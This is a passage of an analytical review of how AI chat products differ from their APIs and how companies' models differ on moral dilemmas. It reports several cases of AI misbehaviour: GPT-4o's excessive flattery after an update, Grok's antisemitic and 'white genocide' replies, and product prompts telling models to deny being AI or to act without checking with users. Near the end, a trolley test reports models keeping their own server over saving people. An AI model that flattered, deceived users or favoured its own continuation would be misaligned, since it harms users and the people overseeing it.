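Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap between API and chat product of any system on any benchmark, at 28.4 points. It cleared both tellers in about 27 of 100 pairs through the API and about 56 in the chat product. GPT 5.3 Instant ranked last of the seven systems through the API but third in the chat products, so anyone choosing a chatbot by its API score would have been misled about it too.

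A high score doesn't always mean good judgment, because a model that blamed every teller would pass every pair. Some of Haiku's gap could come from the API model wrongly blaming more of the innocent tellers, rather than from the chat product excusing more of the guilty ones, but the combined score doesn't show how much.

The circulated prompts had large effects on this benchmark, but they didn't reliably reproduce the chat products' scores. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the prompt brought the API score to within about 2 points of ChatGPT's. For Gemini, the score fell well below the chat product's, and for Opus it moved about 9 points away from the chat product's. For GPT 5.3 Instant, the prompt widened the gap from 3 points to 14.

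Results on the other benchmarks were also mixed. With the prompts added, repeated API answers agreed 95.4% of the time, close to the chat products' 94.8%. But the average absolute gap fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copied prompts may have been wrong or out of date, or other parts of the products may matter more.

Haiku's gap is the biggest and the least explained, because Wang and colleagues did not test Haiku with a system prompt. Gemini's score fell by 30 points when they added one, so a system prompt could in principle account for all of Haiku's gap.

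Sampling is a less likely cause. Changing the temperature or top-p made no significant difference in any of eight tests, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one. Those tests covered the bias and common-sense questions but not the quarrels. However, when Haiku judged the same pair twice through the API, it gave the same result 96% of the time, which suggests that few pairs were close to a tie. A lower temperature could therefore hardly have changed the result for 28% of pairs.

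### Twenty turns with a troubled user

People often talk to a chatbot at length instead of asking for a single verdict. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to delusions, conspiracy theories or speculative ideas. Each of 14 opening messages went to both ChatGPT models, once through the API and once on the website, where research assistants pasted in the user's messages by hand.

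Two assistants graded every reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as recommending professional help. They rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. The table gives the average total per reply.

| | 4o, API | 4o, website | 5, API | 5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful behavior | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

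ChatGPT-4o behaved much better on the website than through the API, referring users to outside help about 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. Only the ChatGPT-4o gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. For ChatGPT-5, the difference of 0.31 in harmful behavior is smaller than the standard error of either figure, and the difference in helpful behavior is borderline. An auditor who tested only ChatGPT-5 might have concluded that the API was a fair substitute for the website.

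Routing might explain the ChatGPT-4o gap. Around the time of the tests, OpenAI announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and there is no sign that the API does this. Suppose that a share s of the website's ChatGPT-4o replies really came from a model that behaved like ChatGPT-5 does through the API. The harmful behavior then gives:

12.70 × (1 − s) + 1.95 × s = 7.40, so s ≈ 0.49

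The same calculation for helpful behavior gives s ≈ 0.44. The two estimates are close, as expected if the website was mixing two models, but a system prompt that made GPT-4o more cautious could also have produced intermediate results. If routing explains the results, much of the website's good behavior came from GPT-5's weights, even though the user had selected GPT-4o.

The gap between the API and the website also depended on the length of the conversation. ChatGPT-4o was much worse through the API at first, but after about turn 15 its harmful behavior was similar on both. On the website, its referrals to outside help peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while those of ChatGPT-5 rose until near the end. A one-reply test would have missed these changes and might have made ChatGPT-4o look more careful than ChatGPT-5.

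The researchers also compared their October 2025 API results with a benchmark run from August that used the same 14 openings. In August, ChatGPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, the ratio had reversed. Differences between the two test set-ups probably don't explain the change, because ChatGPT-4o's results stayed about the same. The ChatGPT-5 endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI may have replaced the weights behind it.

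One weakness of the API results is that the requests went through OpenRouter instead of OpenAI's own API. Another audit stopped using OpenRouter because the scores it got there differed from those it got through the companies' own APIs by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

### Refusals on one side only

In the other audit, *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement began with accepted ideas about evolution, then presented migration as a threat to an ethnic group's genetic interests, a view that mainstream biologists reject. All the models correctly rated a sound control statement high and a refuted one low.

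The ratings from xAI's Grok changed several times within four months. Each row of the table compares models with the same name.

| Date and model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025, Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| Mid-November 2025, Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| Late November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first round, the website's ratings ranged from 10 to 92. About a week later they had settled between 70 and 75, with no announced change of model. Scarso and colleagues suspect a new system prompt, because Musk had reposted a message about one on November 7. But the website may have started routing requests to Grok 4 Fast instead of Grok 4, in which case the ratings changed because the model weights were different. This would explain the ratings at least as well, since Grok 4 Fast rated the statement exactly 70 in all 20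 of its API runs later that month.

In February, Grok answered 0 in 13 of the 15 website runs and gave 40 and 42 in the other two, so the average of 5.5 doesn't describe a typical reply. In one run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret the bare zeros as a breakdown, because Grok's reasoning versions gave moderate ratings with explanations. An instruction to reject such claims might also produce bare zeros, and the replies contain too little text to tell which explanation is right.

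Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 runs on the website, saying that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. Through the API it answered 25 every time. Fifteen refusals in 15 runs imply a true refusal rate of at least about 78%, so even a small audit can detect a difference this large. Temperature probably does not explain the difference. The API ran at temperature 0 and the website's temperature is unknown, but if refusal had also been the more likely response through the API, Claude would have refused there nearly every time at temperature 0.

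In *Kernels of Selfhood*, by contrast, GPT-4o refused mostly through the API. Its refusals also depended on the experimental condition. In one control condition, it left at least one question unanswered in each of the 20 API rounds, so the researchers moved their main studies to the website. A general instruction on the website to be helpful would not explain why GPT-4o refused so much more in one condition than in another.

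Scarso and colleagues conclude that a model's stance is an effect of its deployment and not a stable property of the model. Their API results count against the second half of that claim. Grok 4.1 Fast rated the statement about 75 in both November and February, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it 15 both times, so the difference between the models was stable when both were accessed through the API. The results also show that such a difference may disappear, or even reverse, on the website.

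### Answers from personal accounts

Auditors normally use clean accounts, but most people use chatbots that have some record of them. For *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave 11 psychological questionnaires to 22 models through their APIs. They also asked 15 volunteers to give the questionnaires to the chatbots they regularly used, and compared the results for seven models. The models scored lower on hostility and aggression through the API, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the chat products to have stricter safety measures.

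The comparison can't show that the products themselves made the models more hostile. The volunteers used their own accounts, which had memory functions. The API prompt also asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chat product prompt asked for an accurate answer that matched the model's state. All the questionnaires were in Russian, so the pattern might not hold in English.

The volunteers also filled in the questionnaires themselves, and their scores correlated with those of their chatbots (0.63 overall). Fedorinina and colleagues take this as a sign that models partly adapt to their users. But nearly everybody may score high on some scales, in which case a volunteer's scores would also correlate with those of a stranger's chatbot. Comparing each volunteer's scores with those of other people's chatbots would show how much of the correlation comes from personalization.

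### When the company names the cause

An audit can reveal a gap, but usually only the company can look up what it changed. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering users excessively. OpenAI's explanation changed over the following week.

The first explanation was the system prompt. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update's original system message had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". Willison compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the fix. The earlier one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences.

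OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* then announced that the company had gone back to an earlier version of the model, and said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, traced the problem to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes related to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model flatter users. In a timeline that Willison also quotes, OpenAI says it changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the harm quickly and began replacing the model on Monday.

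The flattery came at least partly from the weights, although the first explanation attributed it to the wrapper. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model trained to please will probably respond strongly to an instruction to match the user's tone. Sunday's new prompt may have masked the flattery, while Monday's rollback removed the weights that produced it. Measuring the two contributions would require testing the old and new weights under both prompts, which outsiders could not do with ChatGPT.

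OpenAI also confirmed something that auditors can only suspect. Before a release, OpenAI tries promising models on a small number of ChatGPT users.

xAI has blamed the wrapper for two incidents. In May 2025, the Grok account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that somebody had changed the bot's system prompt without authorization, and it started publishing its prompts. In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code outside the language model, which had given the bot old instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

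If xAI is right, a researcher who tested the same weights through the API at the time would probably have seen neither problem. But a company has an interest in blaming a prompt, which is easier to fix than a model. The explanation for July is also incomplete, because an instruction to match a post's tone does not mention Hitler. How far a model takes such an instruction depends on its weights. GPT-4 and o3-mini, for example, responded very differently to the same instruction about human dignity. Testing other companies' models with xAI's instructions would have helped show how much Grok's weights contributed.

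### What system prompts contain

Companies rarely publish their system prompts, but users often extract them. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected the system prompts of 88 commercial products from six online repositories of leaked or published prompts. They classified individual instructions as protecting users or working against them in eight areas, such as honesty, privacy and the handling of unsafe requests. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels, trained annotators checked them, and three experts had to agree before an instruction counted as problematic.

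Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had protective instructions in all eight areas. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. One prompt instructed the model never to say it was an AI, and another instructed it to steer the conversation in a new direction without being asked. Many of the problematic instructions in coding tools and agents were to act without checking with the user first.

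Some of the instructions would affect answers to moral questions. One product's prompt instructed the model never to discuss sensitive, personal or emotional topics, and to refuse if the user persisted. That product might well refuse to answer the footbridge dilemma, but the refusal would not be evidence about the model's weights. Other prompts instructed the model to avoid "woke" answers or to argue for any political position on request.

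Prompts have also grown, from an average of about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by late 2025. Protective instructions in the prompts for Anthropic's main chatbot increased from 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 for Claude Opus 4.6, and those in OpenAI's increased from 25 for GPT-4o to 83 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A researcher who compares an old and a new version of a chatbot on its website is therefore comparing very different prompts as well as different models.

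Lin and colleagues studied the text of the prompts but did not test whether the instructions changed any answers. Wang and colleagues found with Claude Opus that adding a prompt can move a model's moral verdicts away from those of the chat product. The counts also favor long prompts. They may favor Anthropic too, which ranked best among the companies, because Anthropic's own model proposed the labels. Human reviewers could correct the model's mistakes but may have missed some.

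Lin and colleagues cite a case in which a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison for writing system prompts that got around the ethical limits of the model behind their companion app. The court held the people who controlled the prompt responsible for what the product generated.

### Sacrificial dilemmas in chat products

No published audit seems to have compared a chat product with its API on the switch and footbridge cases. The closest work is *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, which used ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge case in a 2023 experiment with human participants but did not compare it with the API's. Himmelreich and Pfeffer and colleagues both used only the API, so their percentages describe the answers developers get from these models, which may differ from those the public gets from ChatGPT.

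The gap on the forum quarrels may not carry over to trolley cases, because a model can please a user by taking their side in a quarrel, but someone who asks about a runaway trolley usually has no side to take. Refusals are a more likely source of differences, since Claude Opus 4.1 never refused through the API but always refused on the website. GPT-4o's answers on the switch seem especially likely to change in ChatGPT, because its rate of non-answers varied with the wording and even changed within nine days for the same prompt. Its "no" to the footbridge is more likely to stay the same, since it held under every rewording that Himmelreich tried.

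## Comparisons of different companies' models

Many studies compare one company's system with another's and report that one leans further toward utilitarian or deontological answers. The systems differ in their weights and often in their wrappers. If Claude rejects a sacrifice that ChatGPT accepts, the cause may be Anthropic's training, but it may also be OpenAI's system prompt or the way the researchers treated refusals. Some studies rule out these other explanations much more thoroughly than others.

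### Products listed as models

*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Mistral 7B and Perplexity. Perplexity is a search product, not a model. According to the paper, it draws on GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Llama 3 and an in-house model, and adds text retrieved from the web. An answer in the Perplexity row could therefore have come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has its own row. The tables also label Llama 3.1 "Meta AI", the name of Meta's assistant.

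In the trolley cases, GPT-4o, Llama, Perplexity and Claude endorsed pulling the lever but rejected pushing someone. Gemini endorsed both, and Mistral declined to choose in either case. Most of the systems chose only after the researchers pressed them. Gemini's recorded reason for endorsing the push was that a language model cannot replicate the emotional and moral weight of such a decision, which does little to justify the choice.

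The researchers also asked each system to rank five moral values. Five of the six put purity last, but Perplexity put it third and authority last. Perplexity's ranking could come from its in-house model, a web page the product had retrieved, a system prompt, or whichever outside model answered. Neuman and colleagues expect differences between systems to arise after pretraining, from fine-tuning and filters. Nobody can test that explanation for Perplexity without knowing which model produced the ranking.

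Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, tested only products. They gave 12 scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through the public web interface, with the companies' settings, and compared the answers with those Iranian bilinguals had given in earlier studies. If a system declined to answer, they asked it again to pick an option. When the options were to push a man, flip a switch or do nothing, both systems chose the switch. When pushing the man was the only way to save five people, both said no, while more than a third of the human participants said yes.

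In six of the scenarios, the systems rated the morality of a direct sacrifice, an indirect sacrifice and inaction from 1 to 7. Claude gave a higher rating than ChatGPT to ten of the twelve sacrifices and the same rating to the other two. For example, Claude gave 6 to swerving into an elderly woman to avoid a mother and her children, and ChatGPT gave 3. Claude also rated inaction higher in four of the six scenarios and never lower, so it may tend to use higher numbers rather than be more utilitarian than ChatGPT.

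The study also reports that ChatGPT's answers were 82.4% consistent and Claude's 70.6%. These figures match 14 and 12 answers out of 17, a difference of two answers. It is unclear what the researchers varied, because the table's caption refers to older and newer versions of each model, while the text refers to reordered options. Either way, three of ChatGPT's answers and five of Claude's changed, so a difference between two systems on one scenario means little when either might have answered differently with another version or order of options.

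Using the website was a sensible way to find out what the public would get, but it can't show whether the differences come from Claude's weights or from the product around them.

### Fifty-two models and one failing car

A much larger comparison, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covers 52 models and uses the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. Most models judged 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios each, with default settings. The main measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which estimates how much one attribute of a group changes its chance of survival when the other attributes vary at random. For the size of the group:

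AMCE = P(spared | larger group) − P(spared | smaller group)

If a model saves the larger group 80% of the time and the smaller one 20%, its average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 0.6, roughly the human figure. The GPT-4 models had AMCEs above 0.9, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto consider preferences this strong excessive.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the human figure averages over a very large number of people who disagree with one another. A person who always saved the larger group would have an AMCE of 1, and nobody would call their view extreme for that reason. GPT-4's answers come from one set of weights, so they are more like one consistent respondent's answers than a crowd's.

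To compare whole profiles, the researchers calculated each model's distance from the human averages over nine attributes:

distance = √ Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²

The GPT-4 models were closest to people, at a distance of 0.6 to 0.8. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models came next at 0.7 to 0.8, most GPT-4o models were at 0.9 to 1.0, and the Claude models ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). Commercial models were closer than open ones on average, but this difference disappeared when the comparison included only open models with more than 10 billion parameters.

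Part of the effect of model size may have nothing to do with morality. Oh and Demberg found that in Takemoto's earlier study, which used the same prompts, consistently picking one label could look like a moral profile. A program that always chose Case 2 in that study would have had an AMCE of about −0.5 for group size and 0.5 for humans over pets. In the newer study, Google's two smaller Gemma 2 models had −0.4 and 0.6. If the newer scenarios were unevenly distributed in the same way, these scores may reflect a tendency to choose Case 2 rather than a preference for saving humans over pets and smaller groups over larger ones.

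The results are hard to summarize by company. Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku favored passengers over pedestrians, with an average marginal component effect (AMCE) of −0.4, compared with 0.1 for people. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored pedestrians by about as much. One update to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its AMCE for the same preference from −0.7 to 0.7. The distance measure barely reflects this reversal, because −0.7 is 0.8 from the human value and 0.7 is 0.6 from it.

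Newer versions were not reliably closer to people either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama's distance from people rose from 0.8 in version 3 to 1.6 in version 3.1. The companies have since replaced all the commercial models in the study, so the profiles are mainly of historical interest. They show that knowing which company made a model did little to predict its answers in 2023 and 2024.

### Reasons and verdicts

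Two models may save the same people for different reasons. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, developed a method called MoralLens to study the reasons. They wrote 640 short cases about a car with failed brakes, varying the age, gender, status, fitness and number of the people in each group. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons in each reply into 16 types. Eight count as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the person with more years ahead. The other eight count as deontological, such as appealing to the law or protecting the vulnerable. The score for reasons is:

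CDGap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

A reply with three consequentialist reasons and one deontological reason scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A separate utility score measures how often the model saves the larger group when the groups differ in size, from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

| Order of the reply | CDGap | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.052 | 0.792 |
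| Decision, then reasons | 0.230 | 0.641 |

When models reasoned before deciding, they gave more deontological reasons but saved the larger group more often. Whether reasoning first appears to make models more deontological therefore depends on whether a study counts reasons or verdicts. The paper's abstract says that reasoning before the decision tends to favor deontological principles. On average, though, that reasoning was still slightly consequentialist (0.052, where positive values are consequentialist), but less so than the explanations given afterward.

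The result also depends on how MoralLens classifies reasons. MoralLens treats egalitarianism, the idea that all lives have equal value, as deontological. But counting everyone equally is also central to utilitarianism, and models that cited egalitarianism more often tended to save the larger group. Classifying egalitarianism as consequentialist instead would change the CDGap of any model that cites it often.

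Results also depend on which of a company's models a researcher picks. GPT-4.1 nano gave more consequentialist reasons than the full GPT-4.1, and the small Mistral and Gemma models likewise gave more than larger models from the same companies. Samway and colleagues also paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones. The reasoning model had higher utility in all six pairs, though in three of them the ordinary model was already above 0.9. This partly supports Pfeffer and colleagues' idea that reasoning models are more utilitarian. Comparing one company's reasoning model with another's ordinary model can therefore produce an apparent difference between companies that would also appear between the two types of model within either company.

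### Two scores in place of one

Kahane and colleagues argued that willingness to harm and impartial concern are separate, so a single ranking from deontological to utilitarian may not make sense. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 15 models with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Each model rated its agreement with nine statements from 1 to 7, ten times under each of six versions of the instructions, at a temperature of 0.5. Some versions reversed the ratings, so that 7 meant strong disagreement.

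| Respondent | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| ChatGPT (June 2023 version) | 4.78 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |

All the models in the table were less willing than people to accept harm for a greater good. Claude 3 Haiku was less willing to do so than the 2023 ChatGPT, but Claude 3 Opus was more willing than GPT-4, so the ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on which models are compared. Only Google's two models agreed closely with each other on this dimension, and they were far apart on the other dimension.

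Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models reject instrumental harm and strongly endorse impartial beneficence. The conclusion about beneficence describes the smaller models better than the larger ones, since GPT-4 matched the human average and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5 were below it. The human average comes from 282 people, most with at least some college education, though a Latin American sample of more than 15,000 gave similar figures.

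Reversing the scale cancels a model's preference for particular numbers, but it can also make that preference look like a moderate view. A model that answers "6" to every statement on both versions of the scale would average 4, because its 6 counts as a 2 on the reversed version. It would then appear moderate and slightly more willing to accept harm than people are. The researchers tried to catch such cases by discarding 5 of the 30 averages because the answers varied too much. However, they calculated variation across all the statements on a dimension, so a model that firmly agrees with one statement and firmly rejects another could also look inconsistent.

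### Philosophy Bench

*Philosophy Bench* (Brady, 2026) tests what models do as agents, whereas questionnaires and trolley cases elicit opinions. The benchmark, which Brady created with Matt Mandel, contains 100 everyday scenarios in simulated workplaces, where a model can use tools such as a customer database or a code repository. In each scenario, the action with the best outcome breaks a rule. For instance, a vice-president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline, or a doctor wants to enroll a minor in a cancer study without following the protocol.

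For each scenario, the benchmark defines three to five courses of action. Breaking the rule for the sake of the outcome scores +1, keeping the rule scores −1, and a compromise that both theories could accept scores 0. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read the record of what the agent did and vote on which course it took, without seeing the scores. Evasive, incompetent or unhelpful responses count separately as "botched".

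According to *Same prompt, different morals*, The Decoder's news report on the results, Claude models from version 4.5 onward were the most deontological. Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a duty. Claude differed most from the other models on honesty. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models. The GPT-5 family had the lowest error rate, 12.8%, but seldom used moral language and mostly followed the user's preferences.

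It is debatable whether this measures ethics. In both scenarios above, the user asks for the rule to be broken, so an agent can keep the rule only by refusing. A committed Kantian would refuse, but so would an agent trained to avoid anything that might embarrass its developer. At the other end of the scale, an agent that does whatever it is told would score +1 without considering outcomes. The Decoder describes Grok as carrying out ethically charged requests with little moral reflection, which sounds more like obedience than consequentialism.

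Counting botched responses separately partly solves this problem, because evasive replies then don't count as deontological. It doesn't help when an agent refuses clearly and cites the rule. That refusal may not reflect respect for that particular rule, since the models in Pattison and colleagues' study usually defended unjust rules too.

Brady also reports a combined score that reduces a model's lean according to how often it botches a scenario:

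combined score = average score × (1 − botch rate)

A model that averages −0.5 and mishandles 40% of scenarios gets the same combined score, −0.30, as a model that averages −0.30 and mishandles none. The combined score stops a model from looking principled by avoiding the hard cases, but the average and the rate of mishandled scenarios are more informative separately.

Changing what the user wants would better distinguish the explanations. If the user told the agent to follow the study protocol even though skipping a step would save the patient, an obedient agent would follow it, and a consequentialist one would at least object. If keeping a promise required the agent to send a payment that the user would rather delay, a deontological agent should favor sending it, while one that is merely reluctant to act would probably not send it.

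In some of the benchmark's runs, the system prompt favors either consequentialism or deontology. Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses changed the most under these prompts, and it also refused more often with either one. Across model families, deontological instructions made models much more skeptical of arguments from outcomes, while consequentialist instructions made them less skeptical, but to a smaller degree.

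That asymmetry does not always hold. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, the utilitarian framing had the larger effect, though many of their scenarios sacrificed nobody. Engel and colleagues' instruction about absolute dignity did move o3-mini much further than their instruction to save the most lives, but o3-mini had little room to move in the second direction. In Philosophy Bench, an instruction to respect rules is also an instruction to refuse, which an assistant with extensive safety training may follow more readily than an instruction to break rules.

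The public files contain results only for Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't yet use the raw records to check the gap between companies. The benchmark calls Opus 4.7 through an alias, and Brady warns that exact results will drift if Anthropic changes the version behind it.

### Models of late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since Philosophy Bench appeared, but there is less evidence about these. In October 2026, *Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which return a choice and a probability instead of a written reply. They included OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accessed through a special API for decisions, and Jev, a popular model from a smaller company. Jev chose to pull the switch to save five people, and 11 of the other 13 models did so in most of 24 wordings.

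He then put the model's own server on the side track and twenty people on the main one. GPT-6 Luna saved the people in all 48 versions of the prompt (24 wordings, each with two orders of description). Jev kept its server in 16 versions, and one small model kept its server in 47. Utilitarians and deontologists agree about this case, so these differences are weak evidence of which theory a model favors, though they may be better evidence of how well it handles odd wording. With five people at stake, Jev's average score for diverting the trolley was 0.69 under one prompt and 0.39 under a shorter one that mentioned the server's destruction first. Its choice did not change across the three runs of either prompt.

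The models in this test cannot reply in words, so non-answers are not a problem. But the test compares one large company's hosted model mostly with small models that run on a personal computer, so it can't separate the effect of the company from the effect of model size. GPT-6 Luna may also answer differently when it writes replies in a chat product.

Gundlach (2026), in *What Futures Do AI Models Want?*, asked models about AI strategy and the long-term future. The model families mostly agreed but differed more sharply on questions about human authority, where Anthropic's models stood out. He describes this as a small exploratory test that took about two weeks. The Stochastic Parrot's *I Asked 25 Models Their Ethics* (2026), from a largely automated website, reports a similar mix of agreement and disagreement among 22 models that answered twelve forced-choice questions. Where nearly all the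 models agreed, the answers stayed the same when the questions were repeated or the labels changed. The answers that had looked weakest in a single run were also the least stable. The website is a weak source, but this pattern is what one would expect from random sampling. It also makes comparisons between companies less reliable, because companies can differ only on questions where the models don't all agree.

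In *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, a religious benchmark of 46 models, Graham and Noble (2026) found that recent models' scores on ethics still changed significantly when a question included the words "according to Christianity". They also report that Chinese models no longer beat American ones on theological reliability, a difference that had evidently disappeared within about a year.

### How refusals can reverse a ranking

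The way researchers count refusals can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A gives 40 utilitarian answers, 20 deontological answers and 40 refusals, while model B gives 50 utilitarian and 50 deontological answers. If a researcher calculates utilitarian answers as a share of all 100 responses, A looks less utilitarian than B, at 40% against 50%. If the researcher excludes refusals, A looks more utilitarian, at 67% (40 of 60) against 50%.

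The studies made different choices about refusals as well as about how to reach the systems.

| Study | Access and settings | Treatment of non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | Models and at least one product | Pressed for a choice, then recorded "no choice" |
| Barabadi and colleagues | Public websites, unknown settings | Asked again for one of the options |
| bin Ahmad and Takemoto | Models with default settings | Prompt required one of two cases |
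| Samway and colleagues | APIs and open models, mostly temperature 1 | Retried up to ten times |
| Marraffini and colleagues | Named model versions, temperature 0.5 | Dropped averages with too much variation |
| Brady | APIs with simulated tools | Counted separately as botched |

Retrying has the same effect as dropping refusals. If a model declines nine times and then saves the larger group, MoralLens records only that it saved the larger group. That is reasonable for studying the reasons behind decisions, and most models needed fewer than two attempts on average. But if one company's model differs from its rivals' mainly in declining to judge such cases, the results will not show the difference. Philosophy Bench, by contrast, scores a clear refusal to break a rule as deontological.

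Responses from the public website are the weakest evidence that company A's model is more deontological than another company's, because the software and instructions around the model differ as well as the weights. The API omits the product's system prompt, so a difference found there most likely comes from the weights, together with any hidden filters. Default settings such as temperature may still vary between companies. This variation matters most for measures such as the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which depend on how strong a leaning appears.

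### Differences that recur

The most consistent finding is that the companies' models tend to accept redirecting harm to save more people, but not harming someone as a means of saving others. Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta endorsed pulling the switch and rejected pushing the man in Neuman and colleagues' test, and ChatGPT and Claude did the same on the web in Barabadi and colleagues' test. The Greatest Good Benchmark found low acceptance of instrumental harm in nearly every model that gave usable answers. The strong preference for larger groups in the Moral Machine also fits this pattern, because choosing a car's path is closer to pulling a switch than to pushing a man.

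Differences between companies are less consistent across studies. Philosophy Bench ranks Claude as the most deontological model family. Barabadi and colleagues, however, found that an older Claude model approved of each sacrifice at least as readily as ChatGPT did, and in the Greatest Good Benchmark the ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI depends on which of their models one compares. These results concern different model versions and tasks, so they don't contradict one another, but they do rule out the claim that Anthropic's models have always been more deontological than OpenAI's.

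The recent Claude models seem unusual in how they treat rules and authority. Gundlach's result about human authority gives some independent support for this, though his test was small and used different questions. Philosophy Bench is the only evidence for Grok's position at the consequentialist end and for the observation that GPT-5 models avoid moral language.

Wang and colleagues' audit provides a little more evidence that Gemini is steerable. Adding a circulated system prompt changed Gemini 3 Flash's score on the forum quarrels more than any other system's. However, each company's prompt was different, so Gemini's may just have been the most disruptive. Costa and colleagues found no clear pattern by company in how much models changed when they played different characters.

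MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of such tests, notes that they reach different conclusions because they define moral competence differently. The meaning of "deontological" also varies. The studies above use it for refusing to push a man, citing equality, rejecting a statement about collateral damage and declining to hand over a customer database, and a model could easily do one of these without the others.

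### Post-training or refusal policy

The differences found through APIs probably come from post-training, since product system prompts can't explain them. Samway and colleagues also compared four open models before and after a stage of training on preferred replies, using the same prompts. After this training, all four saved the larger group more often, and the three larger models gave more deontological reasons. In Tülu 3 70B, utility rose from 0.80 to 0.88 and the CDGap fell from −0.07 to −0.12. Different companies' versions of this stage could plausibly produce different leanings. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is consistent with this explanation, since it sets standards of honesty substantially higher than those of ordinary human ethics, and Claude differed most on honesty in Philosophy Bench.

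But the weights also contain the results of pretraining. Neuman and colleagues assume that all the companies train on much the same text, so any differences must arise later. The companies don't publish enough about their data to confirm this, and Itzhak and colleagues found that a model's biases followed its base model more than its fine-tuning data. A difference between two companies' finished models is therefore evidence about their weights, and only indirectly about their post-training. The 52-model study also found splits within the Claude and Gemini families, so for older models there was often no stable family difference to explain.

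A rival explanation is that the differences reflect default prompts and refusal policies, which should be considered separately. Default prompts could explain much of what researchers see on public websites, but not what they see through the API. A refusal policy may be in a filter or a system prompt, but a company can also train it into the model's weights. The resulting difference between companies would then come from post-training, but it would still not be a difference in moral outlook.

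The most plausible reading of the Philosophy Bench results seems to be that Anthropic trained recent Claude models to be unusually strict about honesty and about requests that break rules, and that this strictness would carry over to other products built on those models unless a customer's instructions overrode it. It is much less clear that the training also made Claude more reluctant to sacrifice one person to save five. An agent can refuse to give confidential data to a sales manager and still think that someone should pull the switch in the trolley problem, as most deontologists who accept the doctrine of double effect would.

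## How to tell the model's contribution from the product's

To find out whether a difference between two chat products comes from their models or their wrappers, a researcher has to test each model in each wrapper.

Suppose product 1 runs model A in wrapper 1 and product 2 runs model B in wrapper 2. A researcher tests all four combinations of model and wrapper on the switch case and records how often each gives the utilitarian answer.

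| | Wrapper 1 | Wrapper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 40% |
| Model B | 70% | 30% |

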